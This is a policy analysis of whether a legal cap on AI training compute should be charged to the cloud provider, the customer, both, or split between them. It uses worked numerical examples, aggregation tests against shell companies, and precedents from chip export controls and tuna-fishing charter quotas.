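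Each new provider also raises the ceiling by 10 units. P could sell three-quarters of its chips to three unrelated investment funds, which would rent them out. The chips would stay in the same buildings, but their four owners would have a combined allowance of 40 units. A rule on affiliates would stop P from doing this with subsidiaries, but not with unrelated buyers.

A regulator could prevent this by fixing the national total and dividing it among providers in proportion to their fleets. A new owner's allowance would then come out of the existing providers' shares, which would make the provider rule a fairly solid limit on total training. But the government would have to choose the total, and Lab A could still buy as much of the total as it could afford.

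### A limit on the training share

The provider rule has a different effect when the limit is a percentage. Suppose a law lets each company use at most 30% of its compute for training. The result for P again depends on how the law treats the 30 units that P rents out or uses to train models for customers.

| Treatment of the 30 units | P's training share | Result | Most training P could count |
|---|---|---|---|
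| Service to outside customers | 6 of 40 (15%) | Passes | 12 units, all for its own models |
| Not P's compute | 6 of 10 (60%) | Fails | About 1.7 units, all for its own models |
| P's training | 36 of 40 (90%) | Fails | 12 units, for itself and customers together |

The last column assumes that P's fleet stays the same size. Where the rented chips are left out, it also assumes that P keeps using 4 units to serve its own users.

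Only the last treatment is a provider rule. P would have to cut training on its chips from 36 units to 12 and find other work for the 24 units freed. If it kept its own 6 units of training, it could sell the other 6. If it couldn't find enough inference customers, it would have to cut training further, because idle chips would presumably not count as compute used.

A percentage limit closes one of the gaps in the fixed budget. P would gain nothing by selling parts of its fleet to outsiders, since 30% of four small fleets is the same as 30% of one large fleet. But each extra unit of inference would let a provider host about 0.43 extra units of training. A cloud company with a huge inference business could host many training customers, while a specialist that rents mainly to AI labs for training would have to change its business. Lab A could use all of its rented compute for training as long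 as its providers did enough other work.

Under the most lenient treatment, P could double its own training without breaking the limit, and nobody would count the customers' training unless a separate rule required it. A legislature could easily adopt this treatment by accident if it wrote "service to customers" with chatbots in mind.

### Few companies and large buildings

Despite these gaps, the provider rule has practical advantages. Only a small number of companies can supply enough compute for frontier training, and their data centres are hard to hide. A regulator would deal with perhaps a few dozen firms, which already measure chip use to bill their customers.

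The US government has tried to identify such companies before. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required owners to report any cluster that had fast connections between its machines and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. That threshold is equivalent to about 50,000 H100s at their rated 8-bit speed. At a quarter of that speed, a cluster of this size could do nearly 8 units of training a year. So a list based on the order would have covered most providers large enough to exceed a 10-unit budget, but not those that owned only several smaller clusters.

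Providers can also act quickly. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, compared rented compute with exported chips. A government has little control over who uses a chip, or for what, once it has been exported, whereas a cloud company can measure each customer's use and reduce it or shut it off at any time. This is a good argument for giving providers a part in enforcement, but it applies equally if the budget belongs to the customer and the provider only enforces it.

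The closest American precedent for a limit based on ownership is the chip-diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025 to control exports of AI chips. It let companies export chips fairly freely to the United States' closest allies and continued to block nearly all exports to China and other countries under arms embargoes. It capped most other countries at about 50,000 H100s each over three years. Large cloud companies based in the United States or one of its closest allies could apply to build beyond those caps if they kept at least 75% of their AI computing power within the United States and those allies, and no more than 7% in any other single country.

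The rule counted chips by where they were located and where their owner had its headquarters. If a Malaysian company had imported 10,000 H100s and rented them all to a lab in California, the chips would have used up a fifth of Malaysia's ceiling, while a Malaysian lab renting 10,000 H100s in Texas would have used none of it. A separate part of the rule partly addressed remote training by restricting exports of the unpublished weights of models trained with more than one unit of compute, but the chip count still ignored the remote user.

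Heim and Egan pointed out in 2023 that American export controls did not stop Chinese companies from using controlled chips remotely through cloud services. They opposed banning all such rentals and recommended know-your-customer checks on large users, with restrictions on specific companies of concern.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the diffusion rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The administration objected to the burden on American companies and to the treatment of friendly countries as second-tier. The rule shows that officials were willing to write a detailed limit based on location and ownership, but no one has seen how providers would have behaved under it. It would also have been easier to administer than a training budget for each provider, because officials would have counted chips without having to establish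 what the chips were doing.

A provider rule covers chips in the country that adopts it, and perhaps chips that country's companies own abroad. If Q and S were foreign companies with foreign data centres, Lab A could move its 14 units out of the regulator's reach. Heim and colleagues see this as a general weakness of national oversight of cloud companies and argue for international agreement.

### Renting from a rival

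Many large providers also develop AI models, or have invested heavily in companies that do. If P is allowed 10 units and uses 6 itself, 4 are left for its customers, and if it uses all 10, they get none. Charging the provider would therefore let P limit its competitors' training and cite the law as the reason.

Anthropic's prospectus already warns that cloud suppliers that compete with the company could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini reports, and that they may learn things about its operations that help them compete. A provider rule would make both problems worse, because suppliers would have to divide a limited allowance between themselves and Anthropic, and find out how much of Anthropic's work was training.

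SpaceX's contract with Anthropic shows what the choice might look like. SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), the draft prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 20 May, gives the original terms. In the passage Willison (2026) quotes, SpaceX described using its compute for its own products, "such as Grok 5", and renting some of it to others. Grok 5 was then in training at Colossus 2, where Anthropic would also rent capacity. Anthropic would pay the $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

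SpaceX proposed the short notice. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said that SpaceX might need the compute back (Stocktwits, *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*). In June, SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily rent the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models if the agreements ended (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*).

The companies have since extended the arrangement. Anthropic's October prospectus put the total at up to $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Neither side can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. After that, either side can again leave with 90 days' notice.

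Suppose SpaceX had a training budget of 10 units a year. Colossus 1 alone, which is slightly larger than P's fleet, can do about 44 units of work a year. If Anthropic used 23% of that capacity for training, it would exhaust SpaceX's budget, and SpaceX would have to stop training Grok. SpaceX seems unlikely to accept this for long. It could keep both the rent and its training budget by renegotiating the contract so that Anthropic used the site only for inference, which would not count against the budget.

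Providers might not always favour their own models, because renting compute to rivals may earn them more. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, SpaceX now makes more than half its money this way, and Musk has warned that it might be more profitable than developing new AI capabilities. The rent also helps to cover the operating loss of SpaceX's AI business, which The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* puts at $2.469 billion in a single quarter. A provider in this position might well sell most of its training allowance if a rival offered enough. But SpaceX rents out its compute today without giving up any legal right to train. Under a fixed budget, each unit it sold to Anthropic would leave one less for Grok, so the price would have to make up for that too.

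A law could reserve part of each provider's allowance for outside customers. If half of P's 10 units were reserved, P could use at most 5 to train its own models and would have to offer the other 5 to customers. Heim and colleagues note that many industries restrict how a platform's owner may compete on it, and suggest that similar rules might suit cloud computing. The regulator would also have to watch prices, since P could technically comply by offering the 5 units at a price nobody would pay.

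Developers could protect themselves by finding providers that don't compete with them. Anthropic has started to do this for its own reasons. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, outside partners will secure sites and power and run data centres, and Anthropic will lease the compute from them for $125.2 billion over five years. If the law treated each independent partner as a provider, each would bring another 10 units of allowance that Amazon, Google and SpaceX could not withhold. If it treated Anthropic as the provider, Anthropic would get 10 units of its own and could still buy more from everyone else. Either way, a developer would benefit under the provider rule from adding data centres, and the total amount of training allowed by law would rise.

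## Charging the customer

Under the provider rule, Lab A could buy 18 units of training from three providers because nobody added up its purchases. A *customer rule* applies the limit to the customer's total. Training compute counts towards the total of the company that rents the chips or orders the training, whoever owns the machines.

| Company | Units under the provider rule | Units under the customer rule | Position against a limit of 10 |
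|---|---|---|---|
| P | 36 | 6 | 4 left |
| Lab A | 0 | 18 | 8 over |
| Lab B | 0 | 8 | 2 left |
| Company C | 0 | 4 | 6 left |

Only Lab A is over the limit. Splitting its purchases among P, Q and S no longer helps, because the 4, 7 and 7 units still add up to 18. Renting out compute uses none of P's allowance for its own models, so P can't cite the law as a reason to turn away a competitor. Lab B is charged for its 8 units only if R, the reseller, discloses who its customer is.

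If Lab A cuts back to 10 units, the training on P's chips falls from 36 units to 28. But the rule doesn't cap the total, so P can rent the freed capacity to a new lab with an unused allowance. New providers raise the total under the provider rule too, but a new provider needs a data centre, while a new customer needs little more than a registered company and some money.

### From invoices to a running total

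To apply the rule, a regulator must identify each customer, collect its chip-hours from every provider, convert them to FLOP, and add them up early enough to act on the result.

Providers usually know their large customers. Heim and Egan noted in 2023 that anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate for them, and that cloud companies often built clusters for particular customers. But P can know Lab A's purchasing manager well and still not know who owns Lab A. Heim and Egan therefore want providers to record a customer's key personnel and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. They expected this to be easy because a federal requirement to report beneficial owners was due to take effect in January 2024. The Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025, so a provider would probably have to collect the information itself.

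*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a study of how to enforce American export controls on chips, describes a fuller version of this check. A seller would collect a high-risk buyer's registration number, parent companies and subsidiaries, shareholding percentages and directors, along with the chips' intended use and location. It would then run the names through software that searches corporate filings for links to blacklisted companies. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as medium, because the software can miss a well-hidden owner if its data are incomplete or old. They also consider it suitable for checks before a sale but not for continuous monitoring. Enforcing a training budget would require repeating the check, since a mid-year change of owner can change whose allowance a company is using.

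The hours are easier to collect because providers already meter them for billing. Providers seldom let two customers share an AI chip, so each hour usually belongs to one account. Avellar and Grunewald convert the hours into FLOP using Heim and colleagues' method, with a default utilisation rate for providers that can't measure the real one.

All providers would need the same default, because the regulator adds their figures together. If one provider used the running example's 56 million H100-hours per unit and another used the roughly 70 million that Heim and Egan's assumptions imply, then for a customer with 280 million hours at each, the first would report 5 units and the second would report 4.

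Training on a company's own machines produces no invoice, so P would have to report its own 6 units, and an inspector would have to compare the report with the size of P's fleet.

Heim and Egan suggest warning customers as they approach a threshold, for example at 50% and 80% of it. A customer that reaches the threshold would then have to pass an identity check or lose access. Under a budget, the provider would have to refuse further training even to a customer it knew well. Lab A trains at a steady 1.5 units a month, so if it started in January, it would get warnings in April and June and have to stop in late July.

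### Adding up across providers

Avellar and Grunewald also propose "compute provisioning audits", which would measure compute almost as a customer rule needs, but are meant for a different limit. The United States might let a foreign cloud company buy American chips only if it supplied no more than a set number of FLOP to customers outside the United States. The company would link its allocation logs and bills to each customer's identifier, calculate the FLOP for every job, add them up, and check the result against the total hours it had billed. Twice a year it would send the totals to an accredited auditor or to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls.

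They describe the audits as a new idea of medium effectiveness. They also consider them fairly invasive, so they suggest auditing only customers who use more than a certain number of GPU-hours per quarter. They think a government could start the audits within about a year. Two reports a year would be too few for a training budget. Lab A's reports would show 9 units at the end of June, which is legal, and 18 at the end of December, when the training is over. The audits also count all the compute a provider supplies, so a training budget would have to subtract inference.

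Avellar and Grunewald write that the proposal would probably need a platform on which cloud companies share information, because a customer could spread its work over several providers at once. They compare this to the way banks share signs of fraud. Ansari (2026), who rates twenty ways of monitoring and controlling AI chips in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds the same weakness in billing records. Regulators could use these records today, but each provider's records cover only its own customers, and a customer that one provider refuses can go to others. If Lab A buys 3 units from each of six providers, it trains with 18 units, but no provider sees it reach the first warning at 5 units.

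Heim and Egan would use a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two organisations find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. A provider would learn only that a customer near the threshold was also using a lot of compute elsewhere. This protects other customers' privacy, but in the six-provider case, providers would have to start matching customers whose use was well below half the limit, and a match doesn't show a customer's total use.

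A central register might be simpler. It would keep a balance for each customer, as a bank does for a payment card. Before starting a 2-unit job for Lab A, P would check with the register whether Lab A had 2 units left. The register would return yes or no and, if yes, reserve the units. P would not see what Lab A was doing at Q, and Lab A could not use its last 2 units at both P and Q at once. The register would also fit Heim and Egan's advice on competition law, that companies should send sensitive figures to the government and not to each other.

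### Splitting the work under one name

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) study developers who divide or disguise their work to stay under a per-run threshold. A developer might train a model in stages, each on a different account, run parts of the job at the same time at different providers, or add fake internet traffic to make training look like serving a public chatbot.

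Their method rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training.
- Those companies can record how hard the chips and networks are working without reading the customer's code or data.
- They know who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to each other or to a central body.
- A developer won't wait more than about 18 months for a model.

The last assumption makes the task easier because the method only has to make evasion take at least three years, not prevent it entirely. By then, the model would be out of date.

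Their procedure first sorts jobs by three measurements: total operations, operations per second, and traffic between machines. A job counts as training if the customer declares it as training or if all three measurements are above set levels, and as "potentially training" if at least one is. They suggest setting the level for total operations at a hundredth of the legal threshold, so that the pieces of a divided run are still flagged. A second procedure examines every period in which a customer's suspicious jobs ran. It adds up jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the sum or the average speed is too high, an inspector reviews the jobs.

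Seferis and Fist argue for the method step by step but don't test it on real or simulated workloads. They argue that developers can't hide a run by dividing it into stages, because the sum stays the same, or by adding fake activity, because that can only increase the measurements. Running parts side by side is harder to rule out. In small experiments, with models of up to a billion parameters on four servers of eight chips each, researchers cut the traffic between servers about 500-fold. Seferis and Fist think that even a 1,000-fold cut would leave visible traffic in a frontier run. They concede that the method would fail if developers could train parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end.

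This exception matters much less under a training budget. A regulator doesn't need to know whether two of Lab A's jobs belong to the same model, because both count towards the same 10 units. But sorting training jobs from other jobs matters more. A false alarm does little harm if it only leads to an inspection, but under a budget the regulator must charge a job in full or not at all. A large chatbot service would pass the level for total operations and be classed as "potentially training" all year. Developers also run many small experiments on a few machines, and these might fall below all three levels.

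The second procedure also starts from a single customer's identity. If Lab A appears under two names, the regulator has to link them before it can add up the lab's compute.

### Splitting the company

Suppose Lab A moves 8 of its 18 units to A2, a separately owned company. Lab A now has 10 units and A2 has 8, so both are within the limit, although the chips do the same work as before. To catch this, the law needs an *aggregation test*, a rule for treating two companies as one.

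Suppose an investor friendly to Lab A owns all of A2. Several of Lab A's researchers also work at A2 and run its training. Lab A supplies the partly trained model they start from, pays the cloud bill, and receives the finished model.

| Test | What links A2 to Lab A | How A2 could avoid it | Who gets caught wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common control | Nothing, unless a contract counts as control | It already does, by having a separate owner | Rival labs with the same majority owner |
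| Shared staff | The researchers who work at both | Hire a separate team | Companies that use the same contractors |
| Shared weights | The model that passes between them | Hand over training data or methods instead | Companies that license a private model and adapt it |
| Common funding | Lab A's payment of the cloud bill | Have the investor pay | Start-ups with the same investor |

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define affiliates by common control. This is the most predictable of the four tests, because companies usually know who their parents are. But it would cover A2 only if A2 were set up carelessly. A regulator could argue that Lab A controls A2 through a contract that dictates what A2 trains, and since neither text defines control, a court might agree. The test would also make two competing labs share 10 units if a government fund owned most of both, even if they never exchanged any code.

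Shared staff is strong evidence in A2's case, but it would make a poor automatic rule. P's engineers train Company C's model, so such a rule would treat P and C as one organisation with exactly 10 units. If P's engineers then took an order from another company, the three together would exceed the limit. Academics with two jobs would cause similar problems.

The shared-weights test looks at the model that training produces, and it is the hardest test for Lab A to avoid if it wants A2's model. It would also cover two companies that trained parts of a model independently and merged them, a case that Seferis and Fist's method misses. The test has to exclude published weights, or everyone who fine-tuned the same free model would count as one organisation. Even then, a bank that licensed a private model from Lab A and trained it further on its own records would count as one organisation with Lab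 A. A narrower rule would keep Lab A's and A2's accounts separate and charge Lab A only for the 8 units used to train the model that A2 delivers. A2 could still give Lab A training data instead of weights, which would need a separate rule.

Common funding works best if it is based on who pays for a particular training job. If it included any investment, it would group most of the industry together, because a few investors hold stakes in many AI companies.

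No single test is good enough to merge accounts in every case. A workable law might automatically merge companies under common control and treat other links as grounds for an investigation. The companies could then show that they work independently. The regulator could also ignore any pair of companies whose combined training is below 10 units, which would spare most academics, contractors and small start-ups.

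Two recent cases show how hard these links are to find. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre on behalf of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. If the report is right, Speedmatrix's role was much like A2's, and a count based on who operated the chips would have charged the wrong company. The second case concerns ownership. *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) uses corporate records to trace a web of companies connecting Megaspeed, a major buyer of Nvidia chips, to past investment by the Chinese state. A regulator in such a case would have to find the old investment and decide whether it still amounted to control.

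A limit on the share of compute used for training would reverse Lab A's incentive. If Lab A uses all its compute for training and the law allows 30%, splitting the company achieves nothing, because each part would still be at 100%. Lab A would do better to merge. With 18 units of training, it needs a total of 60, so merging with a business that runs 42 units of inference would bring it exactly to the limit. An aggregation test for a percentage limit would therefore have to guard against companies that are joined only in name.

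### American rules for cloud companies

The United States has no general know-your-customer rule for cloud companies. The Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024, but AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as not enacted.

The proposal had three main parts, according to the law firm Blank Rome. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to verify customers' identities. They would also have to report foreign customers that they knew were training large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. And the department could restrict certain foreign customers' access. "Knowledge" would include awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not escape the reporting duty by avoiding the facts, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance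 Requirements*. The proposal was based on two executive orders, one from the end of President Trump's first term and the other Biden's order on AI. Trump revoked Biden's order, which removed part of the proposal's legal basis.

The proposal would do little for a training budget even if the department adopted it. It covers only foreign customers, so it would exclude an American Lab A, and it doesn't require anyone to add up a customer's use across providers.

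A narrower rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre that will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Data centres must check for direct and indirect ownership or control. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026), which is why export controls had not stopped Chinese companies from renting chips abroad.

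The same document formally rescinds the diffusion rule, which counted chips by location and owner. BIS has replaced it with a rule that depends more on who the customer is, although it also added licence requirements for shipments to five countries, including Malaysia. The licence requirement continues after the sale, so a data centre that later takes on a Chinese customer needs a licence at that point. Data centres that already had such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get one. BIS is taking comments until 19 January.

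The rule's threshold does not apply to a customer's total across data centres. It is 12 million on a scale that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with, or about 760 H100s. At the running example's 56 million H100-hours per unit, that many chips do about 0.12 units of work a year. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several networked to work as one. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold at each, yet have enough chips in total for more than one unit a year.

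### Chartered fishing boats

Fisheries regulators have had to answer the same question about hired boats. Under international agreements, countries receive quotas for the fish their boats may catch. If Country X hires a boat that sails under Country Y's flag, the catch has to count against one of their quotas.

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT, 2013) applies a customer rule to chartered boats, counting their catch against the quota of the country that charters them. As far as possible, a boat may not use its flag country's quota during the charter, and it may never work under two charters at once. In the preamble to this recommendation, which replaced one from 2002, ICCAT warns that charters could seriously undermine conservation measures if they are not properly regulated.

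Both countries must notify ICCAT when they make the arrangement. The chartering country gives the boat's name, registration and description, the names and addresses of its owners, the species and quota involved, the length of the charter, the flag country's consent, and the measures it has taken to apply the rules. The flag country confirms its consent, describes its own measures, and agrees to comply with ICCAT's conservation rules. Both report the end of the charter. The chartering country also reports the catches, and by 31 July each year it files an account of the previous year's charters, including the fishing effort and the share of it that observers covered, which must be at least 10%.

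National and European law implement the flag state's duties. An EU text, *Control and Inspection Measures Applicable in Zone 1* (2004), bars a chartered boat from fishing against the flag state's quota. This is stricter than ICCAT's rule, which applies only "to the extent possible". The EU text also requires the flag state to record the boat's catches separately from those of its other boats. In British law, *Common Control Measures* requires a fisheries administration to notify ICCAT when it consents to a charter and when the charter ends.

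For compute, P would correspond to the flag country and Lab A to the chartering country. P would report the 18 units it supplied to Lab A separately from its own 6, and Lab A would report using 18 units at P. Each report would provide a check on the other, and a regulator could inspect a sample of jobs, as observers watch a sample of fishing trips.

The precedent is also useful for managed training because ICCAT's recommendation excludes bareboat charters, in which the customer hires a boat without a crew. The crewed charters it covers resemble Company C's order more than Lab A's rental of bare chips. If the same logic applied, C would be charged for its model even though P's engineers did all the work.

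But fishing quotas avoid the problem of A2, because a country that has used up its quota can't create a second country, whereas Lab A can set up a new company in a few days. ICCAT also limits chartering to its own members and requires the chartering company to be legally established in the member that charters the boat. A training budget has no such fixed list of account holders, so it would need the aggregation tests that ICCAT can do without. A boat also works under one charter at a time, while P's fleet serves several customers at once, so separate records are more important and take more work to keep.

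### Accuracy against secrecy and cost

The best argument for the customer rule is that it charges the company whose decision the limit is meant to influence. Lab A decides to train, pays for the compute and keeps the models. It also knows which of its experiments matter most, so it can give up the least valuable 8 units. Under a provider rule, P would ration training by price or by contract without knowing what the training was for.

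The customer rule also works better across borders. If Q and S are foreign companies, an American regulator can still charge Lab A for the 14 units it buys from them. The regulator may not be able to demand their records, but it can demand Lab A's, and an auditor can compare Lab A's reported compute with its payments to cloud companies. Large customers could therefore report their own totals first, and the regulator could use providers' records to check them and to look for customers that had failed to report. This should take less work than joining every provider's records from the start. It would miss A2 if Lab A had left no trace in its accounts, but so would a simple total of Lab A's cloud use.

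Developers would object to the loss of secrecy. A monthly total can reveal when a lab has begun a large training run, and several of the companies that would supply the data compete with their customers. Heim and Egan warn that rules that seriously reduced customers' privacy would provoke an industry backlash and could send customers to countries with fewer rules. If P could get only a yes or no from the register, it would not learn Lab A's total, but the government would still hold a very sensitive file on every large developer.

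The cost of the register depends mostly on the size of the smallest customers it includes. Heim and Egan expect critics of their scheme to cite the estimated $56.7 billion that banks and other financial companies in the United States and Canada spent on financial-crime compliance in 2022. They reply that financial checks cover every customer and every transaction over $10,000, whereas very few companies approach one unit of training.

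A budget would have to start lower, because a customer can reach 18 units through many smaller purchases. If the register ignored any account with less than 0.1 units a year (5.6 million H100-hours, or about $11 million at $2 an hour), it would still leave out nearly all of a cloud company's customers. Lab A would need more than 80 accounts to hide its 8 extra units below that floor.

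## Charging both, or dividing the charge

Lab A can get round a provider rule by buying from more providers, and round a customer rule by buying under more names. A legislature could address both by charging the full amount to each side, so that extra training would require extra providers as well as extra names. This closes gaps but disadvantages developers that rent. The legislature could instead divide the charge between the two sides, but that mostly loosens the limit.

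### One formula for all the rules

Suppose a customer runs a training job of size *c* on a provider's chips. The regulator adds α*c* to the provider's account and β*c* to the customer's, where α and β are fixed shares between 0 and 1. The provider rule sets α = 1 and β = 0, and the customer rule does the reverse. The joint rule sets both to 1. In a split rule, the shares add up to 1. A job that an organisation runs on its own chips counts once, in full.

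Suppose a developer wants to train as much as the law allows. It buys from N providers that serve nobody else, under K names that the regulator has not linked. Every account has the same limit, L, and the developer's total training is T.

All of T runs on the providers' chips, so the regulator charges their accounts αT in total. Between them they have N × L of allowance, so T can be at most NL/α. The K names face the same arithmetic. Their accounts take βT in total and hold K × L, so T can be at most KL/β. The training has to fit within both limits, so the smaller one decides:

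**Most training = L × min(N/α, K/β)**

If a share is zero, that side has no limit and its term drops out.

The developer can reach this figure by dividing T equally among the N × K possible pairs of a provider and a name, so that no account fills up before the others on its side. Under the joint rule with three providers, two names and a limit of 10 units, the formula gives 20 units. Six contracts of 3⅓ units, one for each pair, would charge every provider 6⅔ units and every name 10.

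| Rule | α | β | Three providers, one name | Three providers, five names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider rule | 1 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Customer rule | 0 | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Joint rule | 1 | 1 | 10 | 30 |
| Equal halves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 60 |
| Three-quarters to the provider | 0.75 | 0.25 | 40 | 40 |

These are legal ceilings, and a developer may run out of chips or money before reaching them. Real providers also have other customers and models of their own. P has only 4 units to spare after its own training, so P, Q and S together could offer Lab A 24 units rather than 30.

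The joint rule always allows the smaller of the amounts allowed by the provider rule and the customer rule. With five names, Lab A could train with 50 units under the customer rule but only 30 under the joint rule, because it would need two more providers to reach 50. This is useful protection against shell companies, which are much easier to set up than data centres. But if Lab A has only one name, the joint rule limits it no more tightly than the customer rule does.

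A split rule is never tighter than the joint rule, because dividing by a fraction makes both terms larger. At worst, when the shares are in proportion to the number of accounts on each side, the developer can use up every account on both sides, for a total of L × (N + K). With three providers and one name, charging three-quarters to the provider allows 40 units, more than the provider rule alone allows.

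### Sixty-six units of charges for 36 units of training

In the running example, P trains its own models with 6 units and hosts 30 for customers.

| Company | Charge under the joint rule | Against a limit of 10 | Charge under equal halves | Against a limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 36 | 26 over | 21 | 11 over |
| Lab A | 18 | 8 over | 9 | 1 left |
| Lab B | 8 | 2 left | 4 | 6 left |
| Company C | 4 | 6 left | 2 | 8 left |
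| Total | 66 | | 36 | |

The joint rule produces 66 units of charges because it counts the customers' 30 units twice. (Charging R, the reseller, would count Lab B's 8 units a third time.) This double counting does no harm if the regulator only compares each account with its own limit, but it would be a serious mistake in a national total. Statistics on AI hardware usually avoid it by counting only one side of each rental. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), for example, does not count tenants if it has already counted the operators whose clusters they use. A regulator with a joint rule would need a similar convention for anything it published.

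Splitting each charge equally makes the total match the 36 units of training that took place. But halving a customer's charge doubles its effective limit. Lab A passes with 18 units of training because the regulator counts only 9 of them.

The legislature could try to make up for this by halving every limit to 5 units. For rented chips, this would have the same effect as the joint rule. But jobs on a developer's own chips count in full, so a developer that trained on its own chips could use only 5 units, while one that rented could use 10. The law could count those jobs at half too, but it would then be the joint rule with every figure divided by two.

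### Renting uses two allowances

The joint rule has the opposite bias. A developer with its own chips can do 10 units of training and use only its own allowance. If Lab A rents, the same training uses 10 units of Lab A's allowance and 10 units of its providers'. P can spare 4, so Lab A has to find another 6 from companies willing to give up some of their own allowance.

The effect on today's largest developers would be uneven. Google could give its whole allowance to DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so they would face the shortage of training time that a provider rule creates as well as a limit of their own.

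Large developers could avoid the shortage by buying chips. Ten units take about 560 million H100-hours, which is what roughly 64,000 H100s provide in a year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, 64,000 would cost $2 billion, not counting buildings and power. Renting them for a year at $2 an hour would cost about $1.1 billion. A company of Anthropic's size could afford to buy them and keep renting machines for inference, but a start-up probably could not. The joint rule would therefore burden small developers most, because they would still need a provider with allowance to spare, even though they are the least likely to come near the limit themselves.

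The law would also have to define ownership. If legal title were enough, P could sell Lab A 64,000 chips in January and agree to buy them back in December. The chips would stay in P's building, maintained by P's staff, but the training would use one allowance instead of two. A rule that treated any long exclusive lease as ownership would be simpler to apply, but it would exempt many of the contracts through which large labs now rent.

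If developers owned more of their compute, regulators would also have fewer invoices to check. Epoch AI is less certain about Google DeepMind's compute than about OpenAI's, largely because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among the lab, cloud customers and other uses.

### Separate limits, or a single charge

One way to remove the bias is to give each company two accounts, one for the training it hosts and one for the training it orders. Every job would count towards one hosting account and one ordering account, even when the same company hosts and orders it. Suppose the limits are 40 units for hosting and 10 for ordering. P hosts 36 units and orders 6, so it is within both limits. Lab A orders 18, so it is 8 over the ordering limit, and it would still be 8 over if it bought its own chips.

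With these limits, the most that a developer could train is the smaller of 40 × N and 10 × K. A developer with one provider could therefore use up to four names before the hosting limit stopped it. The hosting limit would mainly be a backstop against shell customers. The regulator would have to choose it carefully, because a limit as low as 10 would cause most providers the same shortages as the provider rule, while a very high one would never stop anyone.

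Providers could instead face a cap on the chips they own. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that such a cap can be verified without checking what the chips do. An inspector only has to confirm that the owner has declared all its large clusters. But a cap on chips also restricts inference, which a training budget is meant to leave unrestricted.

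Another approach is to treat the provider and the customer as a single organisation. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute that goes into a project, and allows a "developer" to be several companies in a formal partnership. This makes sense for a per-run threshold, where the aim is to get one model's total right, but it would be harsh under a training budget. If P and Lab A were partners, the regulator would count their 24 units once, but the two companies would share a single allowance of 10 units.

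The simplest remedy is to charge only the customer and require both sides to report. This gives up the joint rule's protection against shell customers, but a training run then uses the same amount of allowance whether the compute is rented or owned, and the regulator still gets records from both sides.

### Matching two sets of records

Baker and colleagues use this kind of double reporting as the basis of their scheme for international agreements. Organisations that own large amounts of AI compute would declare it, and those that use it would declare what they do with it. Verifiers would then check that the declarations were accurate and complete. Under a training budget, the regulator could start by comparing P's report on Lab A with Lab A's report on P.

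| What happened to the 18 units | P reports | Lab A reports | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies report everything | 18 | 18 | None |
| Lab A leaves out 8 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| P leaves out 8 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Both leave out the same 8 | 10 | 10 | None |

A difference shows that something is wrong, but not who caused it. Baker and colleagues suggest that reporting duties can also help identify who did. A cloud company should usually notice a violation on its own machines before an outside inspector does. If it reports the customer, suspicion falls on the customer; otherwise, the company may be complicit.

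Small differences will be common even among honest companies. During training, chips often save memory by repeating some calculations instead of storing the results. Lab A might report the 18 units that its models needed, while P's counters showed 20. The number format also matters, because an H100's rated speed is about twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones. Two companies that estimate operations from chip-hours could therefore differ by a factor of two. The draft treaty counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the operations in the format used, whichever is higher. A budget needs such a rule before anyone can treat a mismatch as evidence of dishonest reporting.

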